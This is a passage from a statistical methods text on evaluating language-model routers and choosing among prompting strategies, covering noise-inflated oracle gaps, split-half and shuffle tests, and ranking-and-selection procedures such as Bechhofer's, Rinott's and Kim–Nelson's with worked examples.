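With one sample per cell, the two quantities look the same in the data, because the highest observed score is 1 whenever any candidate is right. LLMRouterBench calculates its oracle from single answers at a temperature of 0.2, so the oracle measures whether any candidate was correct. For some of the missed questions that Li and colleagues describe, there may therefore be no specialist that answers reliably. If the only correct model was lucky, a router that chose it would usually fail on the next attempt.

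Chen measured the difference between the two quantities for 11 small open models, with 30 samples per cell, and found 0.37 points on GSM8K (school math problems), 3.54 on MATH-500 and 5.10 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Chen also found that most of the gap between routers and the usual oracle remained after subtracting this difference. However, the remaining gap still depends on picking the highest of several estimated probabilities, so the winner's curse can still inflate it.

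### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

A split-half check keeps the luck that influenced a choice out of the score. The evaluator follows these steps:

1. Randomly divide each candidate's samples on each item into two halves.
2. Use the first half to choose the best candidate for each item, and also the best single candidate overall.
3. Score both choices on the second half, and subtract the single candidate's accuracy from the accuracy of the item-by-item choices.
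4. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

If the candidates are identical, the expected result is zero. If they differ, the result is usually too low, because half the samples are often too few to identify the best candidate on an item.

For example, suppose that on each item one of the five strategies succeeds 70% of the time and the other four succeed 50% of the time, with each strategy the specialist on a fifth of the items. Every strategy then has an average accuracy of 54%, and the true oracle gap is 16 points. Over many items, the calculations give these gaps in points:

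| Samples per cell (K) | Observed gap, identical strategies | Observed gap, specialists | Split-half gap, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 29 | 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 19 | 7 |
| 64 | 7 | 16 | 13 |
| No limit | 0 | 16 | 16 |

With four samples per cell, the observed gap is almost the same whether the true gap is 0 or 16 points. The split-half gap is small but correctly shows that the specialists exist. In this example, the true gap lies between the two estimates, which get closer together with more samples.

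### Redistributing the outcomes

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, developed two tests that estimate how large a gap noise alone would produce. Both use answers that the evaluator has already collected. Their simpler test assumes that all candidates have the same success probability on any given item, though items can differ in difficulty. In the running example, it would work like this:

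1. Put all 20 outcomes for an item, four from each strategy, into one pool.
2. Shuffle them and deal four back to each strategy.
3. Do the same for every item and recalculate the oracle gap.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The average is the gap expected from noise, and the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

A single item is weak evidence that one strategy is a specialist, so the test combines the evidence from all items. Suppose five strategies each answer an item four times and get 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 right. When those ten right answers are shuffled among the 20 attempts, at least one strategy gets all four right 21% of the time.

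Shuffling can mislead when one candidate is better overall. It gives some of the stronger candidate's right answers to weaker ones, which then seem to win items they would normally lose. The simulated gap becomes too large and can hide real specialization. The second test therefore keeps each candidate's total as well as each item's total. It assumes

log-odds of success = item's easiness + candidate's overall quality

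where the log-odds of a probability q is ln[q/(1 − q)]. To create a new table, a computer moves a right answer from A to B on one item and from B to A on another, which leaves all the totals unchanged. It accepts or rejects such swaps at random so that each table of counts appears in proportion to the number of ways individual answers could produce it.

Cakiroglu and colleagues showed the difference between the two tests by combining five models of 7 billion parameters with five weaker ones of 3 billion. The observed gap was 0.150. The simple shuffle gave an average gap of 0.148. The shuffle that kept each model's total gave an average of only 0.103, and none of its simulated gaps was as large as the observed one. However, a quality difference that isn't constant in log-odds can look like specialization in the second test. In one simulation with no specialists, that test wrongly detected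 them 33% of the time instead of 5%.

### Five training runs of the same model

In their main experiment, Cakiroglu and colleagues trained one vision-language model five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. They tested the five versions on 240 new problems, drawing 16 samples from each version on each problem. Average accuracies ranged from 35.5% to 37.6%.

Coverage is the share of problems on which a model's success probability reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, a model needs at least two right answers out of 16 to cover a problem. The oracle covers a problem if any of the five models does, and the oracle gap is the oracle's coverage minus the highest coverage of any single model.

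| Threshold | Observed gap | Average gap after shuffling | p-value | Split-half gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.142 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| 0.10 | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.75 | −0.002 |

At the 0.10 threshold, noise alone would produce about 85% of the observed gap. The test that kept each model's total gave a similar p-value of 0.063. The significant result at 0.05 was no longer significant after correcting for the 156 tests in the study. For average accuracy, which has no threshold, the observed gap was 0.079 and shuffling produced a gap of 0.078.

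These results don't prove that the five models have identical strengths. When Cakiroglu and colleagues simulated small differences spread across all models and problems, both tests detected a true gap of about 0.05 only half the time and almost never detected a gap of 0.02. With 64 samples per cell, power rose to 90% for the larger gap but only 15% for the smaller one.

Subtracting the shuffled gap from the observed gap doesn't give the true gap either. In simulations with 16 samples per cell, the difference was only 14% to 35% of the true gap when the true gap was 0.02 or more. In the example with 70% specialists and four samples per cell, shuffling would produce a gap of nearly 28 points, less than 2 points below the observed gap, although the true gap is 16 points. The difference of 0.017 in the geometry experiment could therefore come from a larger true gap. But when the researchers drew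 64 new samples per cell, the observed gap before subtraction fell to 0.058, and noise would explain about 0.047 of that.

They also tested whether a router could gain anything. A router's choice affects coverage only on problems that some models cover and others don't. If these make up a share D of all problems, and the router picks a model below the threshold on a share e of them, then

router's gain over the best single model = oracle gap − D × e

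Here D was 0.233, so a router had to choose wrongly on fewer than 48.2% of those problems to produce a gain. The best of five kinds of router chose wrongly on 41.1% and gained 0.017, but the 95% interval for that gain ran from −0.033 to 0.038. The other four gained nothing.

Large specialization would be surprising among copies of one model retrained with different seeds, but five different prompting strategies might well specialize more. In the running example, the true difference between any two strategies has a standard deviation of 17 points across items, so some items really have different best strategies.

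### Training that created real specialists

Cakiroglu and colleagues then trained models on either geometry problems or MathVista, a broader set of visual math problems. With the original light training, a pair of models, one from each dataset, had an oracle gap of 0.045 at the 0.10 threshold on 424 problems. Noise alone produced gaps of 0.041 and 0.038 in the two tests, so there was little sign of specialization. The geometry model was more accurate on both kinds of problem.

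This changed with stronger training, in which the researchers tripled the training steps, used more geometry problems and all 366 MathVista training problems, and let training change more of the model.

| Model | Accuracy on geometry | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on geometry | 0.452 | 0.644 |
| Trained on MathVista | 0.388 | 0.678 |

Each model now led on its own dataset. The oracle gap was 0.054, compared with 0.032 and 0.028 from noise, and both tests had p-values below 0.001.

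Even so, sending each problem to the model trained on its dataset lowered coverage by 0.009 at the 0.10 threshold, because the geometry model still covered more problems of both kinds. At the 0.70 threshold, it raised coverage by 0.019, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.040. Judging from the table, it would raise average accuracy by about 1.5 points over using the geometry model for everything. That gain comes only from the 184 MathVista problems, where the specialist leads by 3.4 points.

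### How much headroom other studies found

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, found a much larger advantage from choosing per item. They ran 21 models from nine developers on 16 benchmarks, with ten samples per cell. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. Picking the highest observed score for each item gave 89.4%, or 88.8% after correcting for noise, which is still 6.4 points above the best single models. Models from different developers are more likely to have different strengths than retrained copies of one model.

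To make the correction, Fowler and colleagues calculated how the oracle's score fell as they used more samples per cell, then extended the curve to an unlimited number of samples. They checked the method on simulated data and against a statistical model of topics and difficulty. They found that the simplest curve needs about 50 samples per cell, so they had to use a more flexible one.

Extending a curve from ten samples can miss a large bias on easy items. Suppose 21 models each succeed 90% of the time on an item. Each has a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten, so at least one almost certainly does. The highest score is therefore close to 100% for every sample size from one to ten, and extrapolating this flat curve would miss its eventual fall to 90%. On GPQA Diamond, the oracle's score was 99.0% both before and after the correction. A split-half check on the same ten samples would give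 a useful lower estimate.

The paper's full title also says that benchmarks miss "82% of model performance". This is the average reduction in errors if a user drew ten answers from every model and had a free, perfect checker to pick out any correct one. Choosing one model per item would reduce errors by 54% on average.

The gain from choosing the best model for each problem can be small when the best models are already strong. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, drew 30 samples from each of three models on every MATH-500 problem. The best model averaged 96.1%, and choosing the model with the highest observed score on each problem gave 97.4%. This 1.27-point gain is probably an overestimate, since the same samples determined both the choice and the score. Calling all three models and keeping any correct answer added another 0.59 points, but calling the best one three times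 did almost as well. With one sample per model, the usual oracle could have scored anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which sample Chen used.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on 294 questions at zero temperature, and 5.37% of the results still changed between runs. Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right, and at least one other model got 29 of the remaining questions right. Choosing one model for each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29, and choosing by language as well recovered two more. That left six questions that a more complicated router could recover.

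Requiring two correct answers removes only some of the luck. If 13 other models each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, there would be a 98% chance that at least one was right both times. Lee also chose the model for each task type using the same 294 questions that measured the gain, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. Still, choosing a model for each task type based on 42 questions is much less vulnerable to noise than choosing one for each question, and a user can apply the choice to new questions.

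A gap can remain large after correction and still be impossible to use. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, studied how many answers a small model should generate before taking a majority vote. More votes help when the model's most common answer is right and hurt when it is wrong, so the best number varies by question. With 64 samples on each of 198 science questions, choosing the best number for each question raised accuracy by 14 points for one model and 17 for another, compared with a single answer. After split-half checks, Bahuguna put the likely gains for the two models at 10 to 12 and 11 to 14 points, respectively.

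Part of that gain comes from voting itself. Compared with always using 64 votes, the uncorrected gains were about 12 and 13 points. Bahuguna then tried to predict the best number of votes from how often the first few answers agreed. For the first model, this gave 36.8% accuracy, compared with 36.9% for always using 64 votes. Agreement among the model's answers did not identify which questions it was getting wrong.

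A team that builds a router should therefore compare it with the best single strategy on new items. If the router often picks that strategy, the test can use fewer items than an ordinary comparison, because the team can reuse the strategy's answers on those items, making the difference there exactly zero. Suppose a router chooses Strategy A on 60% of items in the running example, and the variance of an observed difference on the other items is still 0.08. The overall variance falls to about 0.032, so with four samples per cell, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes about 630 items instead of 1,570.

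## Choosing one of several candidates with a fixed sample

If a team can't improve accuracy by choosing a strategy for each item, it has to pick one for all of them. The simplest way is to test every candidate with the same number of samples, fixed in advance, and take the one with the highest observed accuracy. Statisticians have studied this method since the 1950s, when they used it to compare crops and drugs, in a field called ranking and selection. Researchers in the field have since mostly compared simulated designs, such as the inventory policies in the first section.

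### Why no fixed sample works for every lead

Suppose the team compares only A and B, with 200 items and four samples per cell, so the standard error of the gap is 2.0 points. If A's true lead is 5 points, A has the higher observed score 99% of the time. That falls to 84% for a lead of 2 points, 60% for half a point and 52% for a tenth of a point. To have a 95% chance of picking A when its lead is a tenth of a point, the team would need about 216,000 items, and 100 times as many if the lead were a hundredth of a point.

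No rule that uses a fixed sample can guarantee at least a 95% chance of picking the better candidate however small its lead, as *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) explains. To do so, the rule's chance of picking A would have to jump from at most 5% to at least 95% as A's true lead over B passed zero. With a fixed sample, that chance changes smoothly with the true lead, so the rule must fail when the lead is close enough to zero. A procedure that keeps sampling until the evidence is clear can avoid this problem, but the number of samples it will need is not known in advance.

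Before 1954, researchers usually tested the hypothesis that all their candidates were equal. Rejecting it told them that some difference existed, but not which candidate was best. Bechhofer treated the problem as a choice instead, and asked how many observations would make the choice reliable. The user sets δ, the smallest difference that matters, and a probability 1−α. The procedure then has to satisfy

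probability of choosing the best candidate ≥ 1−α, whenever the best leads the second-best by at least δ

If the lead is smaller than δ, the candidates are in the indifference zone, where the user is content with either of the top two and the guarantee does not apply. The probability 1−α must be above 1/M, since choosing at random among M candidates already picks the best one with probability 1/M.

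### Bechhofer's formula

Suppose the team draws n independent samples from each candidate, and every sample has variance σ². The difference between two candidates' observed averages then has variance 2σ²/n. If a candidate's true average is δ below the best candidate's, its observed average will be higher only if sampling error shifts the difference by more than δ in its favor, which is more than δ/√(2σ²/n) standard errors.

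The best candidate wins if none of its M−1 rivals is that lucky. Let h be the number that satisfies

probability that all M−1 rivals have luck below h standard errors = 1−α

The team needs δ/√(2σ²/n) to be at least h, and solving for n gives

n = 2h²σ²/δ²

The value of h depends only on M and α. The random error in each rival's difference from the best candidate follows a normal distribution. These errors are correlated because every difference includes the best candidate's score, so if that score is low by chance, every rival looks better by comparison. Half the variance of each difference comes from the best candidate, which makes the correlation between any two errors 1/2. Statistical tables and short simulations give h, which is the same h as in the formula for multinomial contests.

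Bechhofer called the situation in which every rival trails the best candidate by exactly δ the least favorable configuration. If the formula gives a large enough n for this case, that n is also large enough for any larger leads, but it is often larger than necessary. Suppose the observed accuracies in the running example were the true ones, so that A led its rivals by 1.5, 3, 4 and 8 points. With 200 items and four samples per cell, A would have the highest observed score about 74% of the time. If all four rivals trailed by only 1.5 points, that probability would fall to 51%.

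### Sample sizes for right-or-wrong answers

The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is at most 1/4, so an evaluator can use 1/4 for σ² without knowing any candidate's accuracy. *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (Sobel and Huyett, 1957) provides tables for this case and includes factory processes as one application.

The table below uses δ = 0.05 and a probability of 95%. It assumes every sample comes from a different item and no two candidates share items. The last column gives a more cautious rule that does not rely on a normal curve.

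| Candidates (M) | h | Samples per candidate, Bechhofer's formula | Samples per candidate, Hoeffding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.645 | 542 | 3,506 |
| 3 | 1.916 | 735 | 3,830 |
| 5 | 2.160 | 934 | 4,239 |
| 10 | 2.417 | 1,169 | 4,794 |

Each extra candidate adds another chance that a worse one scores highest by luck, but the number of samples needed per candidate rises slowly. If the best candidate leads by 10 points, a 90% chance of picking it requires 83 samples each for two candidates and about 378 each for 101. The total still grows quickly, from 166 samples to about 38,000.

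Using the maximum variance of 1/4 calls for more samples than necessary when all the candidates are very accurate. Sobel and Huyett offered an alternative for users who already know roughly how good the candidates are. Suppose the best of four candidates succeeds 95% of the time and the others at most 90%. A 95% chance of picking the best then takes 239 samples per candidate, compared with 850 if the method must detect a 5-point lead at any level of accuracy. The saving would be small in the running example, where accuracies are near 0.6 and the variance is 0.24.

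The Hoeffding rule comes from research on multi-armed bandits, which are problems of choosing among options with uncertain rewards. Eckman and Henderson (2018) present it in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*:

n = (2/δ²) × ln(2M/α)

A candidate that trails the best by δ can overtake it only if its average score is at least δ/2 too high or the best candidate's average score is at least δ/2 too low. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each error to e^(−nδ²/2), whatever the distribution of the scores. The rule chooses n so that the two limits add up to α/M. There are at most M−1 such rivals, so the total chance of a bad choice is below α.

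With five candidates, the Hoeffding rule takes about 4.5 times as many samples as Bechhofer's formula. Most of the excess comes from splitting δ in half, which ignores how unlikely it is that the better candidate scores far too low while a rival scores far too high. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between two independent candidates would reduce the number of samples from 4,239 to 1,753. Replacing the inequality with a normal curve reduces it to 1,005, and allowing for the correlation between rivals reduces it to 934.

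The normal approximation is accurate enough for averages of hundreds of answers with accuracies near 60%, so Bechhofer's formula is the practical choice here. The Hoeffding rule is useful when someone needs a strict guarantee and can assume only the range of the scores.

### When the candidates share items

The table assumes that each candidate is tested on separate items, but evaluators of language models normally pair the candidates by testing them on the same items. People who compare simulated designs also pair them, by giving every design the same random inputs. *Let's Do Ranking & Selection* (Nelson, 2022) gives an inventory example in which every policy can be simulated with the same sequence of customer demands.

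To use Bechhofer's formula with shared items, the evaluator replaces 2σ², the variance of a difference between two independent samples, with V, the variance of an observed item difference. The number of items is then

N = h²V/δ²

In the running example, V is 0.08 with four samples per cell and 0.23 with one. For five strategies and a 95% guarantee, the formula gives these numbers of items:

| Samples per cell (K) | Items needed for δ = 0.05 | Items needed for δ = 0.02 |
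|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 2,684 |
| 4 | 150 | 934 |
| 16 | 80 | 496 |
| No limit | 57 | 351 |

At δ = 0.05, the comparison takes 2,150 answers across the five strategies with one sample per cell, or 3,000 with four. Giving each strategy its own items would take 4,670 answers, each to a different item. The Hoeffding rule remains valid with shared items but would still require 4,239 of them, because it does not use the correlation between the strategies' scores or the number of samples averaged in each cell.

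The value of h is based on a correlation of 1/2 between the sampling errors in the best candidate's measured leads over any two rivals. With shared items, this is exactly right if the difference between every pair of candidates has the same variance V, as in the running example. Real candidates are less uniform. For example, two wordings of a step-by-step prompt will probably agree with each other more than either agrees with a prompt for direct answers.

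A team can allow for this by using the largest V among the pairs and a slightly larger h. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the four rivals, gives h = 2.241 and works for any correlation. It raises the requirement at K = 4 and δ = 0.05 from 150 items to 161, so the equal-correlation assumption matters much less than a good estimate of V.

When a benchmark is fixed at 200 items, the team can solve the formula for the lead instead. At K = 4, h × √(V/N) is 2.16 × 2.0, or 4.3 points, so the team has at least a 95% chance of picking the best strategy if that strategy leads by 4.3 points or more. For a lead of 2 points, the guaranteed probability falls to about 63%, compared with 20% for a random choice.

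### The best strategy for a single item

Bechhofer's original formula also gives the number of samples needed to find the best strategy for a single item. Repeated answers to the same item are independent samples with a fixed success probability, so σ² is again at most 1/4. To have a 95% chance of identifying the better of two strategies when their success probabilities differ by 10 points, a team needs 2 × 1.645² × 0.25/0.10², or 136 samples from each. If the team knows that the probabilities are near 95% and 85%, about 48 from each are enough.

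With five strategies, each needs 234 samples per item, or 234,000 answers for all 200 items. In the worst case, the team would still name the wrong strategy on about 10 items. Four samples per strategy on each item are far too few. Even if one strategy succeeds on an item 75% of the time and another only 25%, the team would pick the better one about 93% of the time with four samples from each, if it breaks ties by coin toss.

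By contrast, the same five strategies need only 3,000 answers for a 95% guarantee at a 5-point lead in average accuracy.

### Rinott's procedure for unknown variances

Bechhofer's formula requires the evaluator to know the variance before collecting data. For right-or-wrong answers from separate items, the variance is at most 1/4, so the evaluator can use that value. For paired differences, profits or scores on an open-ended scale, the evaluator has to estimate the variance from a first batch of data.

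Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, warn against putting a variance estimate into Bechhofer's formula. If the estimate is too low by chance, the sample will be too small and the probability of a correct selection may fall below 1−α. They also report that no single-stage procedure can guarantee a probability of at least 1−α when the variances are unknown.

Yosef Rinott published a two-stage solution in 1978, for candidates with independent, normally distributed scores:

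1. Draw n₀ samples from each candidate and calculate each candidate's sample variance, S².
2. For each candidate, calculate h_R² × S²/δ² and round up. This is the candidate's total sample size, unless n₀ is larger.
3. Draw the remaining samples.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average over both stages.

The constant h_R comes from tables or a simulation and depends on M, α and n₀. It includes the factor of 2 from Bechhofer's formula and an allowance for the uncertainty in S².

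Nelson applies the procedure to four designs for a system with backup parts, to find the one with the longest average time to failure. The first stage has 50 simulated runs per design, δ is 1,000 time units and 1−α is 95%. The sample sizes imply that h_R² is about 9.77. Design 1 has a first-stage variance of 82.8 million, so it needs 9.77 × 82.8 million/1,000², or 809 runs in total, 759 of them in the second stage.

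| Design | First-stage variance, in millions | Total runs | Second-stage runs | Average time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 809 | 759 | 9,411 |
| 2 | 63.9 | 625 | 575 | 9,755 |
| 3 | 78.7 | 769 | 719 | 8,356 |
| 4 | 127.3 | 1,244 | 1,194 | 9,119 |

The procedure selects design 2. If Nelson had known the variance of design 1 in advance, Bechhofer's constant would have given 704 runs instead of 809. The extra 15% is mainly due to having to estimate the variance, although Nelson's code also rounds h_R up for safety.

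Rinott's procedure handles unequal noise by giving noisier designs more runs, and its final choice depends only on the averages. Du and colleagues considered a different method for choosing prompts, which subtracts a multiple of each prompt's standard error from its average score and picks the highest result. This favors prompts with steadier scores, so it can pass over one with a higher average accuracy.

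Rinott's procedure assumes that the candidates are independent, which is false when they share items. Hong and colleagues describe variants from the 1980s and 1990s that allow shared inputs, as well as a simpler constant based on the Bonferroni correction. For the five strategies, a team could start with 50 items and four samples per cell, then estimate V for each of the ten pairs. Suppose the largest estimate is 0.10. The Bonferroni constant is 2.31, the 98.75th percentile of a t-distribution with 49 degrees of freedom, which is slightly wider than the normal curve. The team then needs 2.31² × 0.10/0.05², or 214 items in total, so it has to add 164. It would have needed only 150 in total if it had known V was 0.08 for every pair.

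The first stage may affect the sample size only through the variances. For normally distributed scores, a sample's average and variance are independent, so a sample size based on the variance does not favor candidates that started well. With right-or-wrong answers, this is only approximately true, because a nearly perfect score has a small variance. A first stage of 50 items is much safer than one of five.

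The procedure also wastes tests by ignoring the first-stage averages. If strategy E were 20 points behind after 50 items, the procedure would still test it on all 214. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to testing every language model on an equal number of items, which they describe as the most common baseline. Procedures that drop weak candidates early avoid these unnecessary tests.

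### Correct selection and good selection

The guarantee so far is for correct selection, which means choosing the truly best candidate. It applies only if the best candidate leads by at least δ, which nobody can check beforehand. In *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, Eckman and Henderson (2018) argue that this is a serious flaw. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the top two are close together. This may well be true of A and B in the running example, since A's observed lead is only 1.5 points.

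Eckman and Henderson also object that δ no longer represents what the user cares about. A team that would accept a loss of 5 points might set δ at 2 points, hoping to make the guarantee more likely to apply. In the running example, this would raise the requirement from 150 items to 934, although the team did not need the extra precision.

They recommend a guarantee of good selection instead, which means choosing any candidate whose true score is within δ of the best:

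probability of choosing a candidate within δ of the best ≥ 1−α, whatever the true scores are

A guarantee of good selection implies Bechhofer's guarantee, because the best candidate is the only good one when it leads by δ or more. The reverse is not always true. Eckman and Henderson constructed a procedure that picks the top scorer if its lead is large enough, but otherwise picks at random from the candidates ranked third or lower. With a suitable sample size, it nearly always picks the best candidate when that candidate is far ahead. But if the two best candidates are nearly equal and all the others are poor, it often picks a poor one.

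No sensible evaluator would use that procedure, and Bechhofer's does guarantee a good selection. At most M−1 rivals are more than δ behind the best candidate, so the best candidate outscores all of them with probability at least 1−α. When it does, the top scorer must be either the best candidate or a rival within δ of it. The same argument holds, with the same sample size, when the candidates are tested on shared items.

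Fabian (1962) showed in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* how to strengthen Bechhofer's conclusion without lowering its probability. As Eckman and Henderson describe it, the chosen candidate trails the best by at most δ minus its observed lead over the runner-up. In the running example, 200 items support a δ of 4.3 points and A's observed lead is 1.5 points, so the team can be 95% confident that A is within 2.8 points of the best strategy. Kim and Nelson give a later proof by Barry Nelson and David Goldsman, which gets the same result from confidence intervals that compare each candidate with the best of the others.

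Rinott's procedure also guarantees a good selection. In Nelson's example, design 2 finished only 344 time units ahead of design 1, less than the δ of 1,000, but we can still conclude with 95% confidence that design 2's true average is within 1,000 units of the best. This guarantee is harder to prove for procedures that drop candidates early, and Eckman and Henderson found mistakes in some published proofs.

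The criticism is therefore right about what Bechhofer's original guarantee covers, but a team using this procedure doesn't need to collect more data because of it. The team should set δ at the largest loss it can accept and report a good selection.

Neither guarantee limits how bad the choice can be in the remaining 5% of cases. Eckman and Henderson mention an alternative measure, the expected loss, which is the average gap between the best candidate and the chosen one, counting a correct choice as zero. If all four rivals in the running example trailed the best by 2 points, the team would choose wrongly about 37% of the time and lose an average of 0.75 points. Larger gaps would make mistakes less frequent but each one worse. With 200 items and four equally good rivals, the expected loss never exceeds about 0.75 points, whatever the size of the gap, so a team that only wants a reasonable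 choice may already have enough data.

### The same sample in a significance test

Kim and Nelson call Bechhofer's procedure "essentially a power calculation". For two candidates, Bechhofer's formula is the same as the formula for N*, the number of items a significance test needs, with z_power set to 1.645 and z_α set to zero. z_α is zero because the procedure selects whichever candidate is ahead, however small the lead.

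With four samples per cell and a 5-point gap between two strategies, a team needs 87 items for a 95% chance of picking the better one. A significance test needs 252 items for 80% power, and with 87 items it would give a significant result only about 38% of the time.

The difference is greater with five strategies. Suppose the team uses the 150 items that Bechhofer's formula requires, and the best strategy's true lead over each rival is exactly 5 points. The best strategy then comes first 95% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the winner is truly the best, the team would need an observed lead of at least h standard errors over every rival, which is also 5 points here. All four observed leads reach 5 points only when the best strategy has better luck than every rival, which happens one time in five. Raising the chance of a successful claim from 20% to 80% would take about 420 items.

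A significance test limits false positives, whereas a selection procedure always produces a winner, even if all five strategies are identical. This is harmless when the team has to use one of them and they cost the same, but publishing the result as evidence that the winner is better would be misleading.

In the running example, a team with no strategy in place and a δ of 5 points can adopt A, but it cannot claim that A is more accurate than B, because the p-value for that comparison is 0.45.

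## Stopping early or spending samples unevenly

In the running example, the team could save money by dropping strategy E after a few dozen items, or by ending the evaluation once A is far enough ahead. Both shortcuts use the results so far to decide how much more data to collect, and ordinary significance tests don't account for that.

### Why repeated testing raises the error rate

Suppose A and B are equally accurate, and the team tests the gap between them after 100 items and again after 200. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Because the second test includes the first 100 items, the results are correlated, and both tests are significant in about 1.7% of experiments. At least one is significant in about 5 + 5 − 1.7 = 8.3% of experiments. A team that stops at the first significant gap therefore has a false positive rate of about 8.3% instead of 5%, because it never collects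 the data that might have erased an early lead.

The error rate keeps growing with more tests at equal intervals:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

A team that never stops collecting data is certain to get a false positive eventually. Stopping early also exaggerates the lead. With ten batches of 20 items, the standard error after the first batch is 6.3 points, so a team that stops there must have seen a gap of at least 12.4 points.

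In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and ranked them with two standard methods that correct for the number of pairs. With one planned look after 2,000 items, these methods wrongly declared some model better in 3% to 4% of runs. With 200 looks along the way, one method did so in 30% of runs and the other in 51%.

The simplest remedy is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design for ten equally spaced looks requires a gap of 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96. The team can stop early if the gap is large, but it has to plan for about 30% more items than a single test with the same 80% power.

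### The Kim–Nelson procedure

Pocock's design suits two candidates. For choosing among several, Seong-Hee Kim and Barry Nelson published a procedure in 2001 that drops weak candidates along the way. It aims for the same guarantee as Bechhofer's formula. As Goldsman and colleagues describe it, the procedure has these steps:

1. Test all M candidates on the same n₀ items.
2. For each pair of candidates, calculate S², the variance of their item differences.
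3. Calculate h² = (n₀ − 1) × [(2α/(M − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1].
4. After r items, calculate a boundary for each pair, W = (δ/2) × [h²S²/(δ²r) − 1], or zero if this is negative.
5. Drop every candidate that trails a surviving rival by more than W.
6. Test the survivors on one more item and return to step 4. Stop when one candidate is left. If several remain when every boundary has reached zero, choose the one with the highest average.

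The boundary starts wide, because early gaps are mostly noise, and narrows as items accumulate. In the running example, suppose the first stage has 50 items with four samples per cell, δ is 5 points, 1−α is 95%, and the estimated variance is 0.08 for every pair. Then h² is 7.96 and the boundary reaches zero at 255 items. If the observed gaps stayed at 1.5, 3, 4 and 8 points throughout, the procedure would go as follows:

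| Items | Boundary, in points | Strategies remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.2 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 75 | 6.0 | A, B, C, D |
| 100 | 3.9 | A, B, C |
| 125 | 2.6 | A, B |
| 150 | 1.7 | A, B |
| 175 | 1.1 | A |

E would drop out at 61 items, D at 98, C at 116 and B at 160, for a total of 2,380 answers. With the same variance estimate, the two-stage method from the previous section would test all five strategies on 171 items, which takes 3,420 answers. Real gaps fluctuate, so the saving varies between runs, and an unlucky run can reach 255 items.

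Using the same items for every strategy matters as much here as in a fixed design. If each strategy had its own items, the variance of a difference would be about 0.31 instead of 0.08, and the limit would rise from 255 items to 987. Goldsman and colleagues report that moderate departures from a normal curve do little harm, but that performance "seriously deteriorates" if one candidate's successive results are not independent. This is another reason to average items that share a template.

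The procedure still tends to collect more data than it needs. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2015), in *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure*, explain that this is mainly because it must cover the worst case, in which every rival trails by exactly δ. The second-largest cause is the Bonferroni correction, which becomes more wasteful as the number of candidates grows.

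An alternative called BIZ avoids the Bonferroni correction. It converts the candidates' averages into weights that add up to one and drops any candidate whose weight falls below a cutoff, which is about 1.3% for five candidates and a 95% guarantee. In simulations with many candidates, BIZ needed far fewer samples than the Kim–Nelson procedure. But its proof assumes that the candidates' samples are independent, so it cannot use shared items to reduce the number of samples needed. For language models, that limitation probably adds more samples than avoiding the Bonferroni correction saves.

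### Fixing the error probability or the budget

Bandit researchers call the same problem best-arm identification, where each candidate is an "arm" and only the final choice counts. According to Hong and colleagues, bandit researchers usually assume that scores have a limited range, while researchers in ranking and selection assume that scores are normally distributed with unknown variance.

Both fields distinguish two kinds of method. With a fixed error probability, the evaluator keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough, so the number of samples is unknown in advance. The Kim–Nelson procedure works this way, although its first stage sets an upper limit on that number. With a fixed budget, the evaluator allocates a set number of samples as well as possible, and the chance of a mistake depends on the unknown gaps between candidates. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*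 (2026) adds a third approach, in which the evaluator fixes neither and weighs the cost of sampling against the expected loss from a wrong choice.

Successive rejects, a simple fixed-budget method that Audibert and colleagues introduced in 2010, divides the budget into M − 1 phases for M candidates. In each phase, every surviving candidate gets the same number of new samples, and the evaluator then drops the one with the lowest average over all phases so far. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) contrasts this with the original version of successive halving, a similar method that ranks candidates using only the current phase's samples.

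In the original schedule, the number of samples per survivor grows in proportion to 1/M, 1/(M − 1), and so on up to 1/2. Suppose the team has a budget of 1,000 cells, enough to test five strategies on 200 items each. It would drop one strategy after 112 items, another after 140 and a third after 186, and test the last two on 279 items in total. If A's true lead over B is 1.5 points, its chance of finishing ahead of B rises from 77% with 200 items to 81% with 279, though A first has to survive the earlier phases. The team would also need 79 more items than it has.

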